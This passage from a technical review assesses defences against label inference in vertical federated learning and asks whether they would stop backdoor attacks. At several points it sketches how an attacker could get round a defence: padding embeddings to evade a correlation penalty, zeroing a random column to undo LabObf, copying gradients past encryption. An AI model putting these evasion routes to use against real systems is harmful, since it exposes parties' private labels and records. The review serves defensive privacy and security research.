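### Penalising informative embeddings

The active party can instead train the bottom model to produce embeddings that reveal less. *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* adds a penalty to the loss for the distance correlation between the attacker's embeddings and the labels. Distance correlation is a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. With embeddings $Z$, labels $Y$ and a weight $\lambda$, the loss becomes

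$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{dCor}(Z, Y)$$

This defence is weak because the attacker supplies $Z$. *LabObf* (He, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that adds a few extra numbers to each embedding. The attacker trains a small network on its labelled records to generate these numbers so that the extended embedding has a low correlation with the labels. This keeps the penalty low, while the original part of the embedding can stay informative.

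The test used Epsilon, a two-class benchmark of numerical features. The penalty reduced model completion's score from 62.7% to 51.4%, and the extra numbers raised it to 59.0%. The joint model scored 77.8% without the penalty, 73.8% with it and 74.9% when the attacker evaded it.

An attacker can evade the penalty, but on Epsilon the attacker would have done about as well by ignoring the joint training. In a separate experiment on that dataset, an attacker with 200 labels and no bottom model scored 61.3%.

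### A fixed disguise for each class

Since the gradients depend on the labels, the active party can also train on altered labels and translate the predictions back afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues do this with a confusional autoencoder, a pair of small networks that only the active party has. The encoder turns a true label $y$ into a fake label $\tilde y$, which is a list of probabilities, and the decoder turns it back into an estimate $\hat y$. Training minimises

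$$L = \text{CE}(y,\hat y) - \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\tilde y) - \lambda_2\,H(\tilde y)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. The first term makes the disguise reversible, the second makes the fake label differ from the true one, and the third spreads it over several classes.

With three classes, "cat" might become $(0.1, 0.5, 0.4)$, "dog" $(0.4, 0.1, 0.5)$ and "horse" $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. An attacker who looks for the most negative gradient entry early in training would label every cat "dog".

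Liu, Zou and colleagues reject a simple swap of class names because one known label would expose the whole class. Their own defence, an autoencoder that produces fake labels, has a milder form of this problem because every record in a class still gets the same fake label. The bottom model must separate the classes to predict the fake labels, and an attacker with a few labelled examples can learn which group is which. They acknowledge this weakness and say the autoencoder isn't effective against model completion, though it did well against their attack on averaged gradients, which uses no labelled records. Discretised gradients did better against model completion but worse against the averaged-gradient attack, so they recommend using both defences.

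### Grouping each label with similar ones

*KDk* gives records of the same class different altered labels. The active party first trains a teacher, a separate network that outputs a probability for every class. For each record, it then takes the $k$ classes that the teacher considers most likely and builds a new label:

$$q_j = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{for the likeliest class}\\ s/(k-1) & \text{for the next } k-1 \text{ classes}\\ 0 & \text{for the rest}\end{cases}$$

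With $k=3$ and $s=0.45$, the label for a photograph of a dog might assign 0.55 to "dog" and 0.225 each to "cat" and "horse". For another photograph of a dog, the other two classes might be "deer" and "cat". The joint model trains on these labels, and its top prediction is still meant to be the true class, so its predictions don't need decoding.

The arrows in the table go from no defence to *KDk*, for the ordinary completion attack.

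| Dataset | Attack, training records | Attack, new records | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.6% → 43.9% | 61.7% → 35.8% | 81.0% → 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (top-5) | 62.2% → 40.3% | 41.0% → 29.7% | 78.5% → 79.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 65.2% → 32.0% | 49.0% → 26.0% | 66.7% → 64.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.3% → 47.5% | 63.7% → 47.4% | 71.1% → 67.5% |
| Criteo | 71.2% → 50.6% | 71.9% → 50.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |

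This is a far better trade-off than altering the gradients gives. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy fell by almost 37 points, while the joint model's fell by 2. However, the attacker's remaining 43.9% is still well above the 17% from the untrained control, so the defended bottom model still leaks a lot of label information. *KDk* doesn't test an attacker that uses only its own features, so the 17% comes from Fu and colleagues.

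The Yahoo Answers result shows the limit on any defence. The attacker's bottom model there is BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text before the joint training. According to *KDk*, this prior knowledge is enough for a basic classification of the questions, and no choice of settings would reduce the attack's success further.

The grouping has to be selective. With ten classes and $k=10$, every wrong class gets the same small probability, and the defence did little or nothing at ordinary values of $s$. All dogs then have identical labels again, as with the autoencoder. There is also a limit on $s$. The true class keeps the highest probability only if

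$$1-s > \frac{s}{k-1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < \frac{k-1}{k}$$

For $k=5$ the limit is 0.8. In the version without a top model, the joint model scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 with $s=0.75$ and 37.5% with $s=0.85$, where the labels favour the wrong classes.

*KDk* performs less well against direct inference. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's accuracy to 38.5% with the joint model at 79.0%, about the same as privacy-preserving deep learning. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the attack's accuracy only to 32.6%, while privacy-preserving deep learning reduced it to 4.5% with similar joint-model accuracy.

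The 38.5% may also be too optimistic. It is close to the one in three we would expect from an attacker who picks any negative entry and can't tell which of the three grouped classes is the true one. But at the start of training the model gives all ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient for the dog photograph is about $-0.45$ for "dog", $-0.125$ each for "cat" and "horse", and $0.1$ for every other class. An attacker who takes the most negative entry in the first few batches should recover the label whenever the teacher's first choice is correct.

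### Splitting each class into scattered targets

LabObf, the defence that He and colleagues propose, goes further by making the altered label partly random. It assigns each class two target numbers, interleaved so that neighbouring numbers belong to different classes. With two classes, "low risk" might become 0.1 or 0.6, and "high risk" 0.35 or 0.85. The joint model learns to predict the number, and the active party reads off the class of the nearest target.

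A random choice between 0.1 and 0.6 would be impossible to learn from the features, so each party adds a column of random whole numbers from 0 to 200 to its data. The passive party reports its column to the active party. A record gets its class's first target if its two numbers add up to 200 or less, and the second target otherwise. He and colleagues found that both columns are necessary, because when only the active party had one, the attacker's embeddings stayed almost as well separated as without the defence.

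Unusually, they also measured how well the attacker does without a bottom model:

| Dataset | Known labels | Completion, no defence | Attacker alone | Completion under LabObf | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 200 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 50.4% | 77.9% → 73.2% |
| Bank (marketing) | 200 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 52.4% | 86.9% → 85.3% |
| CovType (forest types) | 140 | 57.2% | 54.0% | 43.7% | 76.9% → 68.2% |
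| Fault (fault types) | 90 | 74.2% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 82.9% → 74.4% |

He et al. count it as a strength that the attack does worse than the attacker could do alone, but an attacker in that position would use its own classifier instead. Against LabObf on Epsilon, that would give it 61.3% rather than 50.4%. Measured against that fallback, the defence lowers the attacker's result by between 1.8 and 5.2 points. The joint model loses between 1.6 and 8.7 points, which is more than the attacker loses on every dataset except Bank.

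There was little to protect on these tables of numbers, which may be the more interesting result. Joint training added at most about five points to what the attacker could already do, compared with more than 60 in the CIFAR-10 control. This fits the suspicion that the control overstates the leak, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

The attacker also seems able to use the random column to get around the defence. Under the published rule, a record whose attacker-side number is 0 always gets its class's first target, whatever the active party's number is. After training, the attacker could set its column to 0 for every record and complete the model as usual. Each class would then correspond to a single target, and much of the scrambling should disappear. He and colleagues tested a passive party that reports false numbers during training, which reduced the joint model from 73.8% to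 50.3% and would therefore be noticed, but changing the column afterwards on the attacker's own computers would leave no trace.

LabObf also takes longer to train. The increase ranged from 28% on CovType to more than fivefold on Epsilon, where LabObf also used twice as many epochs. He et al. attribute most of the increase to preparing the data, which would matter less in a long training run.

### Label differential privacy

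None of these label disguises comes with a guarantee. Label differential privacy does. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one record's label can never change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$:

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one label, and $S$ is any set of outcomes. The usual method is randomised response. Before training, the active party keeps each label with probability

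$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+C-1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other $C-1$ classes at random. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=2$, it keeps about 45% of the labels, and each wrong class gets about 6%.

An attacker using direct inference would recover these noisy labels exactly, but only 45% of them would be correct. The attacker could then improve its accuracy by training a classifier on them. "Dog" is still by far the most common label among the photographs of dogs, so a classifier with enough photographs can learn what dogs look like and correct many of the false labels.

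The mathematical guarantee holds, but it only limits how much any one person's label affects the outcome, and so what the model can memorise about that person. It doesn't limit the general patterns the model learns from everyone's labels, and in the CIFAR-10 control those patterns accounted for more of the attacker's accuracy than memorisation did. Liu, Lou and colleagues cite *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* for the same conclusion, that strong label privacy does not make label inference infeasible.

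He and colleagues object to the false labels this defence introduces, especially when one class is rare. Suppose 3% of viewers buy a product, and the active party keeps 90% of the labels and flips the rest. True buyers labelled "buy" make up 2.7% of all records, and non-buyers labelled "buy" make up 9.7%. Almost four in five of the "buy" labels used to train the joint model are then false.

### Moving the cut layer

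In their 2026 paper, Liu, Xu and colleagues move the cut layer towards the input, without changing the labels or gradients. The passive party then runs fewer layers, while the total number in the network stays the same. They base this defence on their mutual-information argument, but the defence only requires that labels become easier to extract in later layers, so it does not depend on the disputed proof.

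The table compares a cut at the second-to-last layer with a cut three layers earlier. In these experiments, the active party had no features and the attacker was the only passive party, so the attacker had the whole image.

| Dataset | Clustering | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% → 85.5% | 96.5% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% → 18.7% | 43.2% → 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% → 13.8% | 52.8% → 26.5% |
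| SVHN | 73.0% → 20.5% | 83.9% → 64.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5% → 36.3% | 79.8% → 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points in any of these comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues say that accuracy improves, but most of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

They also say that moving the cut by three layers reduces the attacks to the level of random guessing. That is nearly true of clustering on CINIC-10, where guessing would give 10%, but not of completion on any dataset. Completion accuracy hardly changed on MNIST, presumably because the ten digits are easy to tell apart with whole images and a few labelled examples. Without a test of the attacker working alone, we can't know how much of the remaining accuracy a defence could have removed.

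In the cut-layer experiments by Fu and colleagues, an attacker left with a single layer on CIFAR-10 did hardly better than the untrained control, losing nearly all the benefit of joint training. On Criteo, a single layer was still enough for a useful attack, so an earlier cut may be less effective for tabular data than for photographs.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also combined moving the cut with other defences: noise, gradient clipping, compression, the confusional autoencoder and a method that extends each label with random numbers. In every case, an earlier cut further reduced the attacks' success.

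They call the technique "zero-overhead" because it adds no models or noise. The total number of layers stays the same, but the active party has to run more of them and may have to receive more data. In a common version of ResNet-18 for small photographs, the first group of layers outputs 65,536 numbers per image and the last outputs 512. Cutting after the first group instead of the last would make each message 128 times larger, unless the parties compress it.

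The larger drawback is to the passive parties' privacy. An embedding from an early layer usually retains more of the original features, so the active party may be able to reconstruct them. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, advise against moving the cut too far, and leave the trade-off to future work. The insurer's labels become safer but the clinic's patient records become more exposed, so the clinic would have good reason to refuse or to ask for a higher price.

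### Whether these defences would stop backdoors

Blocking label inference should hinder a backdoor attacker that has to search for target-class records during training. VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues both search by comparing gradients, so noisy gradients or disguised labels could make them select the wrong records. But BackSplitVFL and LMP don't search for more records, and the cooperative attack by Lee and colleagues infers its labels before joint training begins, so none of the defences above affects the labels these attackers use.

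Gradient replacement, the backdoor that reuses the gradient of a known target-class record, doesn't need label inference either. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can copy a gradient without being able to read it. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the backdoor to their encrypted protocol, gave the attacker ten known records, and had it multiply each copied gradient by a constant. The backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in some settings while the joint model remained accurate, but the joint model failed if the constant was too large.

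They also report that the confusional autoencoder blocked this backdoor in their tests, and they attribute this to the confusion in the fake labels. It is not obvious why the defence works, because every target-class record has the same fake label. A copied gradient should still push triggered records towards that label, and the decoder should then convert the label to the target class. Perhaps the spread-out fake labels leave the trigger too weak to outweigh the other party's features. If so, the defence works by weakening the trigger rather than hiding labels, and an attacker with a stronger trigger might get past it.

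LabObf could interfere with a backdoor in a different way. If the attacker adds the trigger only to low-risk records, half of them have the target 0.1 and half have 0.6. A model that relied on the trigger alone would predict the average, 0.35, which decodes to "high risk". But the random columns might let the model predict which of the two targets a record has, so this would need an experiment.

The triggerless attack succeeded despite very poor label inference, which suggests that label inference accuracy is not a reliable predictor of the outcome of such an experiment. The attack did fail when the attacker's bottom model barely trained, but an earlier cut might not have the same effect, since the top model's additional layers could still learn to rely on the attacker's features.
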